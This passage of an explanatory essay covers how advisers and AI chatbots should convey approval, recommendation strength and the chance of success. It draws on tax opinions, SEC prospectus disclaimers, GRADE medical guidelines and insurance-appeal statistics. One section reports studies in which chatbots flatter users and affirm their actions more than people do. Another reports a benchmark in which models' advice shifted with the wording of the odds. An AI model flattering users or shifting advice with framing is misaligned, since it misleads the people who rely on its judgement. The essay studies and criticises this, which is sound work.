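Rothman gives several reasons why tax lawyers resist stating their confidence as a number. Numbers look more precise than legal judgement is, and nobody can run the same case many times to check them. Lawyers also like to think that their work differs from "handicapping racehorses". These are fair reasons to give a range or admit doubt, but weaker reasons to leave clients guessing what "should" means.

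In a tax opinion, "should" expresses a prediction, as in "the deduction should be allowed." Rothman finds "should" an odd choice because it sounds like a view of what the law ought to be, which would be useless to a client.

The best-supported position may still fall short of "more likely than not". Rothman gives the example of a transaction with three possible legal characterizations, with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. The lawyer can be quite confident that the third is the most likely and still be unable to write a "more likely than not" opinion for it. Some lawyers would add the chance of a given outcome to the chances of every outcome that is better for the client. Rothman rejects this, partly because an outcome that is better for one business partner may be worse for another.

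Lawyers also disagree about close questions with only two possible answers. Some think one answer must be more likely than the other, so a lawyer can always write an opinion for one side. Rothman leans towards thinking that some questions are too close to call, and that "I just don't know" is then the honest answer.

The ladder works for specialists because each term conveys both a legal consequence and a rough forecast. It suits laypeople badly for the same reason, because "substantial authority" sounds like a winning case but usually means a losing one. An adviser speaking to the taxpayer would do better to state the two separately: "You can claim this deduction without risking the 20% penalty, because there is substantial authority for it. If the IRS challenges it, you'll probably lose. I'd put your chance of winning at about 40%."

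### The approval that a prospectus must disclaim

US securities law prohibits presenting permission to sell shares as approval of them. Companies generally have to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations*, a registration taking effect does not mean that the SEC has found it accurate, judged the merits of the shares or approved them, and it is illegal to tell a prospective buyer otherwise.

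The company must put this on the front cover of its prospectus, the document that describes the offering to buyers. Deloitte's *Registration Statement and Prospectus Provisions* reproduces the rule with two model wordings. In both, the company states that neither the SEC nor any state commission "has approved or disapproved of these securities" and that any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense. Without the words "or disapproved", a reader might think that the SEC had doubts about the shares.

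Under a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2001), no "action or failure to act" by the SEC counts as approval of a security or a transaction, so the principle also covers inaction.

Some sellers claim SEC approval anyway, and in 2019 the SEC issued an alert warning investors about such false claims, including claims about initial coin offerings, which are sales of new digital tokens. Olshan's *The SEC Warns Prospective Investors to Beware*, from a law firm, notes that the alert did not deal with ordinary registered offerings, which carry the cover statement. The alert is therefore little evidence of whether the statement works, but it does show that promoters expect claims of SEC approval to help them sell investments.

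### Help, silence and refusal

Unlike the drug regulator in the previous section, which issued an approval, AI systems usually convey permission implicitly, by helping with what a user asks. If a chatbot drafts the claimant's appeal letter, the claimant learns that the chatbot's developer allows it to write such letters. The claimant may also conclude that the appeal is worth making, because a knowledgeable friend who helped without expressing doubt would probably think so. But a chatbot will usually draft a letter for a hopeless appeal just as readily.

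Silence can mislead in the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a business plan may assume the plan is sound because the chatbot didn't comment on it. The chatbot could avoid this with one sentence modeled on the prospectus: "I've corrected the spelling and haven't assessed whether the business would make money." If it notices a serious flaw, it should also mention the flaw.

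A refusal creates the opposite risk. If a chatbot won't help to alter the invoice, the claimant may think that the fraud would fail, when it has an 80% chance of getting the claim paid. Some advisers might welcome that misunderstanding, or even encourage it by adding that insurers always catch altered invoices. They would then be supporting a sound refusal with a false forecast. The forecast would also give the claimant a bad reason to be honest, which they would lose as soon as they met someone who got away with it. The chatbot only needs to say, "I won't help with this because it's fraud."

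A chatbot may also refuse only because of its developer's policy. If it declines to discuss a legal medicine, a user could infer that the medicine is illegal, dangerous or useless. The chatbot can prevent this by naming the rule: "I'm not set up to advise on doses, but a pharmacist can help." Nobody seems to have measured how often users draw such conclusions from help, silence or refusal.

### Chatbots that tell users they are right

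Researchers have studied open approval much more closely. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, people were less willing to repair a conflict with another person after interacting with a sycophantic model, and more convinced that they had been in the right. They still rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

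Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this comparison was with a model instructed not to be sycophantic. It can't show whether people would have done better with no AI. Their own experiment included a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring.

In the study, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how to estimate a tax bill and how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either chose directly or talked for a few minutes with a chatbot, based on one of two OpenAI models, before choosing. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favor, a chat should widen the gap between those who leaned towards giving a lot and those who leaned towards giving little.

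The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it made 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices spread around their average). The gap shrank at least marginally significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew in one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

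Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to help users feel confident in their leanings. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user. The gap shrank less than with the ordinary chatbot, but it was not significantly wider than among people who had no chatbot. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that people expect flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. Some of their evidence fits this well. The ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and the gap shrank more among people who used AI at least weekly, who have had more practice at discounting. But people discount correctly only on average, and only for the level of flattery they are used to.

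These results may differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because less was at stake. Few people's pride depends on how they would divide $3, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend badly wants to hear that the friend was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize other results, which are mixed. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models did not change attitudes on four divisive political issues, although models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did. Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement without flattery increased trust in an AI system but hardly changed attitudes to self-driving cars.

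None of these studies measured how likely people thought their chosen action was to succeed. The nearest measure is people's confidence that they had made the best decision for themselves, which they can have without expecting the action to succeed. In the experiment with 30 decisions, this confidence rose among people who had chatted, even on questions of taste that have no correct answer.

Approval is informative only if the adviser sometimes withholds it. A user who has learned to ignore "great plan" because the chatbot approves of every plan will also ignore it when the plan is the best one available.

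### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules of conduct that discourage their models from giving empty approval. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to give honest opinions rather than what people want to hear, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, then respect the person's right to decide. Anthropic also notes that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not imply endorsing it.

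OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the rules on five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. In versions from 2025, OpenAI told models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to raise concerns while leaving the final decision to the user.

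These principles forbid a model from giving a forecast it doesn't believe, but they don't require it to make clear whether it is calling an action permissible, best or likely to succeed. A model could sincerely tell the claimant "I'd support an appeal", respect the claimant's decision, and leave them unaware that the appeal will probably fail. Similarly, under the constitution, Claude should be open about declining but doesn't always have to give a reason, and a user who isn't given one has to guess whether the plan is forbidden, unwise or hopeless.

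### Whether a blanket disclaimer is enough

A developer might object that this is unnecessary because a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes. This is not professional advice" already covers every answer. Such a notice is easy to add and doesn't depend on the model detecting that a user might misunderstand. It may also help the developer in court.

Tax advisers tried something similar for ten years. In 2004 the US Treasury imposed burdensome requirements on certain kinds of written tax advice. Rothman explains that advisers could often escape them by adding a disclaimer that nobody could rely on the advice to avoid penalties. Most began adding it to everything they wrote, and many overlooked that it didn't work in every case.

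The Treasury abolished the requirements in 2014. It explained in the Federal Register (2014) that people were attaching the disclaimer to messages that contained no tax advice. Commenters agreed that the old rules had led to "overuse, as well as misleading use" of disclaimers. According to The Tax Adviser (2014), the government and most practitioners thought that overuse had left the disclaimer with little effect. This is the opinion of people who worked with the disclaimer, and nobody appears to have tested whether clients understood it. The disclaimer was also meant mainly to satisfy a regulation, so it may have been worse written than a notice meant to inform.

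The Treasury still allows advisers to include a disclaimer stating "any reasonable and accurate limitations" of their advice. In the drug-approval trial, a short explanation of what approval does not establish changed people's choices. Both kinds of statement specify the conclusion a reader should not draw.

A disclaimer can be useful even when it is repeated everywhere. The securities statement appears on every prospectus, and it is specific and true of each offering. "AI can make mistakes" is also true of every answer, but it covers only the possibility that the answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover the case of a claimant who is rightly advised to appeal but will probably lose.

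A fixed notice suits a tool that makes only one kind of claim. A website that checks whether an appeal deadline has passed could put the same line under every result: "This checks only whether you can still appeal. It doesn't assess your chance of winning or whether an appeal is worth the cost." A general chatbot may check a deadline, recommend an appeal and estimate its chances in one conversation, so it has to state the limits of each answer.

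## Choosing the best available option and saying how strongly it is recommended

An adviser has to know the alternatives before it can call an option the best available. People often ask about a single action, such as "Should I appeal?", without listing what else they could do. The claimant with the refused $20,000 claim can appeal, take the $3,000 offer or do nothing, which brings in no money. Doing nothing is plainly the worst of the three here, but an adviser should still consider it because it is sometimes the best option, as when a minor illness may clear up before any treatment would work. The adviser needs the whole list to rank the options, even if it shows the user only one.

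The adviser then asks what the person wants, or states the aim it is assuming, and compares the consequences of each option with that aim in mind. It should say which option is best, by how much (on average, the appeal yields $1,500 more than the offer), and which facts would change the ranking.

Overlooking an alternative can make advice look stronger than it is. Suppose the claimant could write the appeal without professional help for $100, with a 20% chance of winning. That option is worth 0.20 × $20,000 − $100 = $3,900. The $1,500 appeal is still the best choice, but its lead over the next-best option falls from $1,500 to $600.

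### The break-even chance

The chance of winning is often the least reliable figure in the comparison, so it helps to know how far it could fall before the advice changed. Call the chance p. The appeal and the offer are worth the same when

20,000p − 1,500 = 3,000

which gives p = 4,500 ÷ 20,000 = 22.5%. This is the break-even chance. Appealing is the better choice for any chance above it, and the adviser's estimate of 30% leaves 7.5 percentage points to spare.

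More generally, if failure returns nothing, the break-even chance of success is the cost of the action plus the value of the next best option, divided by the payoff from success. The better the alternative, the higher the chance of success needed to justify the action.

| Insurer's offer | Break-even chance | Better choice at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10% | Appeal, by a wide margin |
| $3,000 | 22.5% | Appeal |
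| $4,400 | 29.5% | Appeal, barely |
| $6,000 | 37.5% | Accept the offer |

The other figures have break-even points too. With a 30% chance of winning and a $3,000 offer, the appeal still has the higher expected value if its cost alone rises to just under $3,000, or if the payout alone falls to just over $15,000. The limit on the payout matters if successful appeals often recover only part of a claim.

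A claimant learns more from the break-even chance of 22.5% than from "I strongly recommend appealing", because the claimant can then see which disagreements about the odds would change the recommendation. Suppose a lawyer reads the policy and puts the chance of winning at 25%. The lawyer disagrees with the adviser's forecast but would still recommend appealing. At 15%, the lawyer would recommend accepting the offer. The claimant can also use the figure to decide what is worth finding out. If nothing in the policy could plausibly push the chance below 22.5%, a second opinion on the odds won't affect the choice.

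The 22.5% break-even chance depends on the aim assumed in calculating it. Suppose that for the claimant who needs the $1,500 for rent, losing it would hurt as much as losing $6,000 would hurt someone with savings. The equation becomes 18,500p − 6,000(1 − p) = 3,000, and the break-even chance rises to about 37%. With a 30% chance of winning, this claimant should take the offer. An adviser that quotes 22.5% should therefore add that it applies to someone who can afford to lose $1,500.

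The method also needs a common scale for valuing outcomes. A cancer drug may lengthen life, cause nausea and cost a lot of money, each with its own probability, and few patients could value all three on one scale. Medical guideline panels usually describe the strength of their advice in words instead.

### Two ratings in medical guidelines

Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the evidence and the recommendation separately.

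The certainty of the evidence can be high, moderate, low or very low. According to Guideline Central's *Certainty in the Evidence*, "high" means high confidence that a treatment's estimated effect is close to its true effect, and "very low" means the true effect is probably considerably different from the estimate.

The strength of a recommendation is a judgement about the choice. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the extent to which one can be confident that an option's desirable consequences outweigh its undesirable ones. A panel makes a strong recommendation for or against an option when it is highly confident, and a weak one, which some panels call "conditional", when it is less confident.

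| Reader | Strong recommendation | Weak recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All or almost all informed people would make this choice | Most informed people would, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Spend less time on the decision and more on helping the patient carry it out | Spend more time finding out what the patient values |
| Policy makers | Can usually adopt it as policy | Should debate it widely first |

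The insurance example shows why the ratings are separate. Suppose the adviser has poor evidence and thinks the chance of winning could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. Every value in that range is above 22.5%, so the adviser can still recommend the appeal strongly. Now suppose the adviser has excellent evidence, from thousands of similar cases, that the chance is almost exactly 23%. The recommendation should be weak, because the appeal is worth only $100 more than the offer and many sensible people would prefer the certain money.

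A strong or weak rating does not measure an action's chance of success. Andrews and colleagues give folate supplements in pregnancy as a clear case for a strong recommendation, because folate prevents neural tube defects, which are catastrophic, and is cheap with no proven adverse effects. But these defects are rare, so a woman who takes folate will most likely have the same outcome as if she hadn't. Chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer gets a weak recommendation because an appreciable number of women would refuse it, feeling that the small gain in survival isn't worth the side effects.

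A strength rating also means little unless the recommendation names the alternative. Andrews and colleagues give the example of measuring urine volume every hour in patients with acute kidney failure. A panel might recommend this strongly over measuring once a day but only weakly over measuring every two hours.

A recommendation also has to state the values behind it. Two panels used the same trial to compare the drugs clopidogrel and aspirin in patients with diseased arteries. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel, stating that it placed a relatively high value on a small reduction in strokes and a relatively low value on saving money. The panel on peripheral vascular disease recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given the stated values. A reader who saw only the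 two recommendations would conclude that one panel had misread the trial.

UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, does this well in its advice on achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. It suggests surgery for most healthy patients, but adds that those who want to avoid surgery and accept a higher failure rate "can reasonably choose pneumatic dilatation", which stretches the muscle with a balloon. An AI adviser could do the same for the claimant: "I'd appeal, but if you can't afford to lose $1,500, it's reasonable to take the offer."

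### Strong advice on poor evidence

GRADE's developers discourage strong recommendations when the evidence is poor. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), their current guidance, says that recommendations based on low-certainty evidence should be conditional "under all but special circumstances". Agoritsas (2017) sets out five such circumstances, with examples from guidelines.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
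|---|---|---|
| A treatment might save someone in mortal danger, and its harms are tolerable | For the treatment | Oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for avian influenza |
| The benefit is doubtful and the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
| The options seem about equally effective, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Clearing a bacterial infection instead of radiotherapy for an early-stage lymphoma |
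| The options are known to be equally effective, and one may be more harmful | Against the possibly harmful option | Certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| The treatment may do catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a panel in any of these situations would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If a panel strongly recommended oseltamivir for avian influenza and the drug turned out not to work, patients would have taken a fairly harmless drug without benefit, whereas some patients would have died if the drug did work and the panel had hesitated.

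The same reasoning applies to everyday advice. An AI system should firmly tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, even though it can't examine them and the cause may prove harmless. The advice is firm because failing to call in an emergency would be much worse than calling unnecessarily, and the person should not take that firmness as a diagnosis.

### How well panels follow the rules

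In an audit led by Agoritsas, about 69% of all 9,451 GRADE recommendations in UpToDate were weak and 31% were strong. The strength of a recommendation did not always match the certainty of its evidence. UpToDate's editors had made 366 strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence and 147 weak ones on high-certainty evidence.

By the time the reviewers downloaded the full texts, 349 strong recommendations with low-certainty evidence remained. The reviewers judged that 204 of these fitted one of the five situations. Another 47 were statements of good practice with no sensible alternative, such as monitoring patients for the side effects of a hormone treatment, and 38 had better evidence than their label indicated. The remaining 60, or 0.6% of all the recommendations in UpToDate, should have been weak.

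Other organizations did much worse in earlier audits that Agoritsas cites. Of 456 World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations, 73 (16%) were strong but should have been weak, as were 33 of 357 (9%) from the Endocrine Society. In later interviews, some WHO panel members said they feared readers would ignore weak recommendations. The fear was exaggerated, since another study found that countries had adopted 61% of WHO's weak recommendations as national policy, compared with 82% of its strong ones.

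Agoritsas attributes UpToDate's good record to its editors' training. That may be right, but most of the audit team belonged to the group that develops GRADE, and UpToDate had employed or paid two of them. The classification also took a lot of judgement, as pairs of reviewers had to settle their differences by discussion for 43% of the 349 recommendations.

The explanations were not as good as the ratings. Only 21% of the 349 recommendations clearly stated the alternative, and only 3% explicitly stated the values behind the choice. Reviewers approved 74% of the recommendations that clearly stated an alternative, compared with 37% of those that did not. Stating the alternative may make authors think harder, or it may just make sound advice easier to recognize.

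*Going from evidence to recommendations* (Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur, 2018) argues that the problem lies in GRADE itself, which gives detailed rules for grading evidence but leaves panels to judge how to combine it with harms, costs and patients' preferences. These are measured on different scales and can't simply be added up, so two panels could follow every step and still disagree. Mercuri and colleagues also suspect that GRADE is biased towards treatment, because evidence about harms and preferences often comes from surveys and observational studies, which GRADE ranks below the randomized trials that measure benefits.

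Their criticism draws mainly on a 2004 description of GRADE, and the guidance has since become more specific. Guyatt and colleagues tell panels to begin with evidence about what patients value, to set the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important, and to state the values behind each recommendation. Panels still have no formula for the final weighing, but readers can see what a panel weighed, as they can with clopidogrel and aspirin. They can then reject the advice if they would have weighed those factors differently.

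An AI adviser that says "strongly recommended" without giving its reasons is open to the same criticism as GRADE. It has less excuse, because in the insurance case everything is in dollars and the adviser can show the whole calculation.

### How clinicians read the labels

GRADE's labels have precise definitions, but many readers never see those definitions. *Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. It presented four recommendations that named no disease or drug, and asked how many of 100 eligible patients the respondent would treat.

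| Recommendation | Average number treated | Standard deviation | Could not give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Weak, for | 46 | 25 | 26% |
| Weak, against | 19 | 22 | 26% |
| Strong, against | 7 | 21 | 16% |

When treatment was strongly recommended, 87% of respondents said they would treat every eligible patient. They disagreed more when it was weakly recommended. About 9% would treat everyone, 47% would treat only the most promising cases, and 44% would only consider treatment.

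Griebenow and colleagues regard this variation as a failure of the wording. Some of it may be intended, since under GRADE doctors should decide patient by patient when a recommendation is weak, and these respondents had no patients to consider. The average is harder to defend, because GRADE recommendations are weak when most informed people would follow them, yet the respondents would on average treat fewer than half of patients.

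Changing the wording doesn't seem to make the strength of a recommendation much clearer. Andrews and colleagues describe a randomized trial that compared three pairs of phrases for marking strong and weak advice: "we recommend" and "we suggest"; "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"; and "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". No pair was clearly better than the others at conveying strength.

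The word "weak" may be especially misleading. For *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* (2023), Santesso, Beauchemin and colleagues interviewed 33 US doctors, nurses and other staff who treat children with cancer. Some took a weak recommendation to be "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation". The researchers revised their summaries after each round of interviews, and over the first six rounds 15 of 28 participants chose the correct course of action for a weak recommendation. After they changed "weak" to "conditional", all five participants in the last round chose correctly.

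This is thin evidence for the new word. All five participants in the fourth round had also been right when the label was still "weak", and the researchers changed the label and rewrote the definition at the same time. But the misreading is easy to understand, because "weak" sounds like a comment on the quality of the advice, when it means that the choice is close or depends on the person.

Labels might matter less if readers could work from the evidence alone. Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 496 clinicians in ten countries (*Do clinicians want recommendations?*, 2018). Each clinician read two medical scenarios, each with a summary of low or very low certainty evidence. Only one summary came with a GRADE recommendation.

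In the avian influenza scenario, 54% of clinicians who saw only the evidence would have recommended oseltamivir, compared with 79% of those who also saw the WHO's strong recommendation. The recommendation did not improve their understanding, as 39% of each group correctly answered all four questions about the evidence, such as how much the drug reduced the risk. In a scenario about compression stockings for long flights, understanding was worse with a recommendation (44%) than without one (57%).

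Neumann and colleagues call the change in the clinicians' intentions an improvement, but they measured improvement by agreement with the panel, so a bad recommendation could have produced the same result. Their better argument is that 84% of the clinicians who saw only the evidence thought oseltamivir's benefits outweighed its harms, yet barely more than half would have recommended it. Those clinicians had trouble turning the evidence into a decision, which a recommendation helps with. An AI adviser should give one, but it can't assume that a user who follows it has understood the odds.

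### Same odds, different advice

Saying how strongly an option is recommended is useful only if the recommendation is stable. An adviser is responding to the wording if it recommends an appeal when told that the chance of winning is 30%, but hesitates when told that the chance of losing is 70%.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models for this fault with a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS. The benchmark has 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes, each with four possible chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%). In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model had to answer "yes",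 "no" or "uncertain".

The answer changed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and about 98% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". When the answer changed, the loss wording usually made it more cautious. It turned "uncertain" into "no" 1,301 times and "yes" into "uncertain" 681 times, together 92% of the changes.

All seven models had the problem, some much more than others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, changed its answer in 63% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may be more consistent.

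Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with 32 scenarios and three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the questions in a conversational style and asked each one three times. Repeating a question changed the answer in about 7% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss changed it in 34%.

The same test included two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced the changes to 22.8%. Putting both probabilities in the question ("60% that it will, 40% that it will not") reduced them to 6.7%, about the same as the variation from repeating a question.

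Most of the scenarios, however, have a serious gap because they give the odds without saying how much the user stands to gain or lose or what else they could do with the money. An adviser who knows only that there is a 60% chance of "a positive financial outcome" can't work out the break-even chance, so "uncertain" is often the best answer available. A user who mentions only the 40% chance of failure may also be signaling that they are worried, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account. The results show that the models were inconsistent, but not which of the two answers was wrong. A model would get a perfect score by answering "uncertain" every time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that consistent advice can still be bad.

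"Uncertain" can also have two meanings, which GRADE distinguishes. Either the options are close and the user should choose by preference, or the model lacks information that the user should supply. Advice that specified which meaning applied would be more useful, even if the model changed its recommendation just as often.

Developers can make the test fairer by including the stakes. They could give a model the claimant's full situation twice, once stating a 30% chance of winning and once stating a 70% chance of losing. The break-even chance of winning is 22.5% both times, so if the advice changes, at least one answer is wrong.

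## Estimating the chance that the recommended action succeeds

To compare the appeal with the offer, an adviser has to estimate the appeal's chance of winning. If the adviser puts it at 30% when it is 15%, they may recommend that the claimant give up a guaranteed $3,000 for an appeal worth $1,500 on average.

### Defining success

The adviser first has to define success precisely enough that two people who disagree about the odds would later agree on whether it happened. "The appeal will probably succeed" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much money counts as success or when it has to arrive. A better definition is "The insurer pays the full $20,000 within 90 days of receiving a professionally prepared appeal."

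Each part of the definition affects the estimated chance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the US health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers running private Medicare plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. An adviser can't quote that figure as the chance of getting everything the patient requested. The chance also depends on who carries out the action. In the running example, the claimant has a 30% chance with professional help and a 20% chance without it.

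The predicted outcome should also be the one the person wants. A claimant who appeals an insurer's decision wants the money, so it isn't enough to predict that the insurer will accept the appeal for review, even though that is easy to check and very likely to happen.

### From a base rate to one case

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. It is a better starting point for an estimate than the details of a claimant's appeal, which may sound convincing even if most similar appeals fail.

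If the refused claim is for medical treatment, the adviser could start with KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that customers appealed, so about 34% of appeals succeeded. The adviser could instead use another group of appeals, such as those against a refusal to approve treatment in advance, for which KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives rates.

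| Appeals to the insurer | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, claims denied after treatment (2024) | 34% |
| Marketplace plans, treatment refused in advance (2025) | 43% |
| Medicaid managed care, treatment refused in advance (2025) | 47% |
| Medicare Advantage, treatment refused in advance (2025) | 67% |

The chance of winning an appeal also varies by insurer. Among large Marketplace insurers, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16% of the refusals that patients appealed and Centene reversed 54%. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90%.

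An adviser should generally use the narrowest group that matches the case and is still large enough to give a reliable rate. It is hard to judge whether a group is large enough here, because the rules let insurers publish these percentages without the number of appeals behind them. A rate of 16% could come from thousands of appeals or a few dozen.

The next step is to adjust for what is unusual about the case. Suppose that claims over $10,000 make up 40% of successful appeals and 48% of unsuccessful ones. Out of every 100 appeals, 34 succeed, and 34 × 0.40 = 13.6 of those involve claims over $10,000. The other 66 fail, and 66 × 0.48 = 31.7 of those involve claims over $10,000. The chance of winning an appeal over a claim of more than $10,000 is therefore 13.6 ÷ (13.6 + 31.7) = 30%.

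The adviser can repeat this for other facts, such as a supporting letter from a doctor, but has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If expensive claims usually come with a letter, the two facts overlap. Asking why appeals succeed also helps. KFF suggests that some refusals may be reversed because the original request lacked the required documents, a reason that doesn't apply to a claimant who has already sent every document.

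Finally, the adviser gives a range. If 30 of 100 closely similar appeals succeeded, the standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample) is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, from 21% to 39%. The real uncertainty is larger, because past appeals never match the present one exactly. The range is for the chance of success, not the payout, which will still be either $20,000 or nothing.

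Language models may give ranges that are too narrow. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers asked panels of models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The estimates were close to the true rates, but the panels' ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

### How to be 95% sure of a 30% chance

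An adviser can be 95% confident in recommending an appeal and give it a 30% chance of success, based on the same evidence. Suppose 30 of 100 similar appeals succeeded. The 30% estimate is then 7.5 points, or 1.64 standard errors, above the break-even chance of 22.5%. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the true chance is above 22.5% is about 95%, so the adviser can be about 95% sure that appealing is better on average than taking the offer. If 300 of 1,000 similar appeals had succeeded, the adviser could be almost certain.

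This calculation assumes that the facts of the case are certain. Suppose the refusal letter has no date, so the adviser is only 90% sure that the claimant is still within the 60-day limit for appeals. If a late appeal can't win, the overall chance of success falls from 30% to 27% (0.90 × 30%).

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The claimant can still appeal in time | 90% |
| An appeal made in time will win | 30% |
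| The appeal will win, allowing for doubt about the deadline | 27% |
| An appeal made in time is worth more on average than the offer | 95% |

A "confidence: 90%" label beside a recommendation could refer to any of these statements. The adviser can also use the distinction to decide what to check. The appeal remains the better choice if the adviser is more than 75% sure of the deadline, because 0.75 × 30% is 22.5%. If the adviser is less sure, the claimant should call the insurer before giving up the offer.

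*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which two such numbers happen to be almost equal. An AI system estimated a 79.8% probability that an insurer would deny a particular $8,909 claim. Under "model reliability", it also stated that the model is correct about 80% of the time when it predicts a denial. The 79.8% applies to one claim, while the 80% is an average over every claim for which the model predicted denial. The reliability figure would still be 80% for a claim with a 95% probability of denial.

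### Why other people's success rate may not apply

The same system also estimated how changes the user made to the claim would affect the probability of denial. Cutting the processing time from 55 days to the level typical of approved claims would supposedly lower that probability to about 7%. Obtaining approval before treatment would supposedly raise it from 79.8% to 94.3%.

Neither figure is a credible estimate of an action's effect. Insurers probably take longer over claims they already doubt, so faster processing wouldn't remove the doubt. The model had learned which kinds of claims insurers deny, rather than what happens when someone intervenes.

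Economists and statisticians describe the possible results of an action as potential outcomes, and *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) does the same for algorithms that advise people. Each person has an outcome Y(1) if they take the action and Y(0) if they don't, and only one of the two happens. An adviser needs the chance that Y(1) is a success for this particular user, but records show how often Y(1) was a success among people who chose to act. The two can differ because those people may have known something that affected both their choice and their result.

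Suppose 1,000 people have had claims refused, and they have a fair idea of whether their case is strong.

| Type of case | People | Chance of winning | Number who appeal | Number who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Weak | 800 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 18% on average | 200 | 60 |

The published success rate would be 60 out of 200, or 30%. But if everyone appealed, only 18% would win, below the break-even chance of 22.5%. An adviser who quoted 30% to everybody would give most of them bad advice.

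Selection could be severe in real appeals, since KFF found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denials. Its direction is less clear. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but some of the easiest cases never become appeals because a doctor's office corrects the claim and resubmits it. KFF's data don't count such a claim as denied if the insurer then pays it.

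How well people carry out the action can differ too. People who appealed may have had a lawyer, a helpful doctor or more patience than the user has. An adviser can ask about these things, and should lower the estimate if the user plans to write the appeal alone in an evening.

A high success rate may also reflect what would have happened anyway. Most people who take a cold remedy feel better within two weeks, so an adviser can truthfully predict recovery. The remedy is worth buying only if the buyer would do better with it than without it.

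Randomizing is the best way to deal with selection. McLaughlin and Spiess consider randomizing the recommendation itself, which leaves people free to ignore it. Suppose a developer has 2,000 users for whom the choice is close, and recommends an appeal to a random half of them.

| Group | Users | Number who appeal | Number who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the recommendation | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Saw no recommendation | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |

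People who appealed after seeing the recommendation won 25% of the time, which is above the break-even chance. But the recommendation produced 300 extra appeals and only 60 extra wins, so the people it persuaded won 20% of the time and, on average, would have done better to take the offer. This assumes that the recommendation discouraged nobody from appealing and that it affected wins only by leading people to appeal.

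### When many people get the same advice

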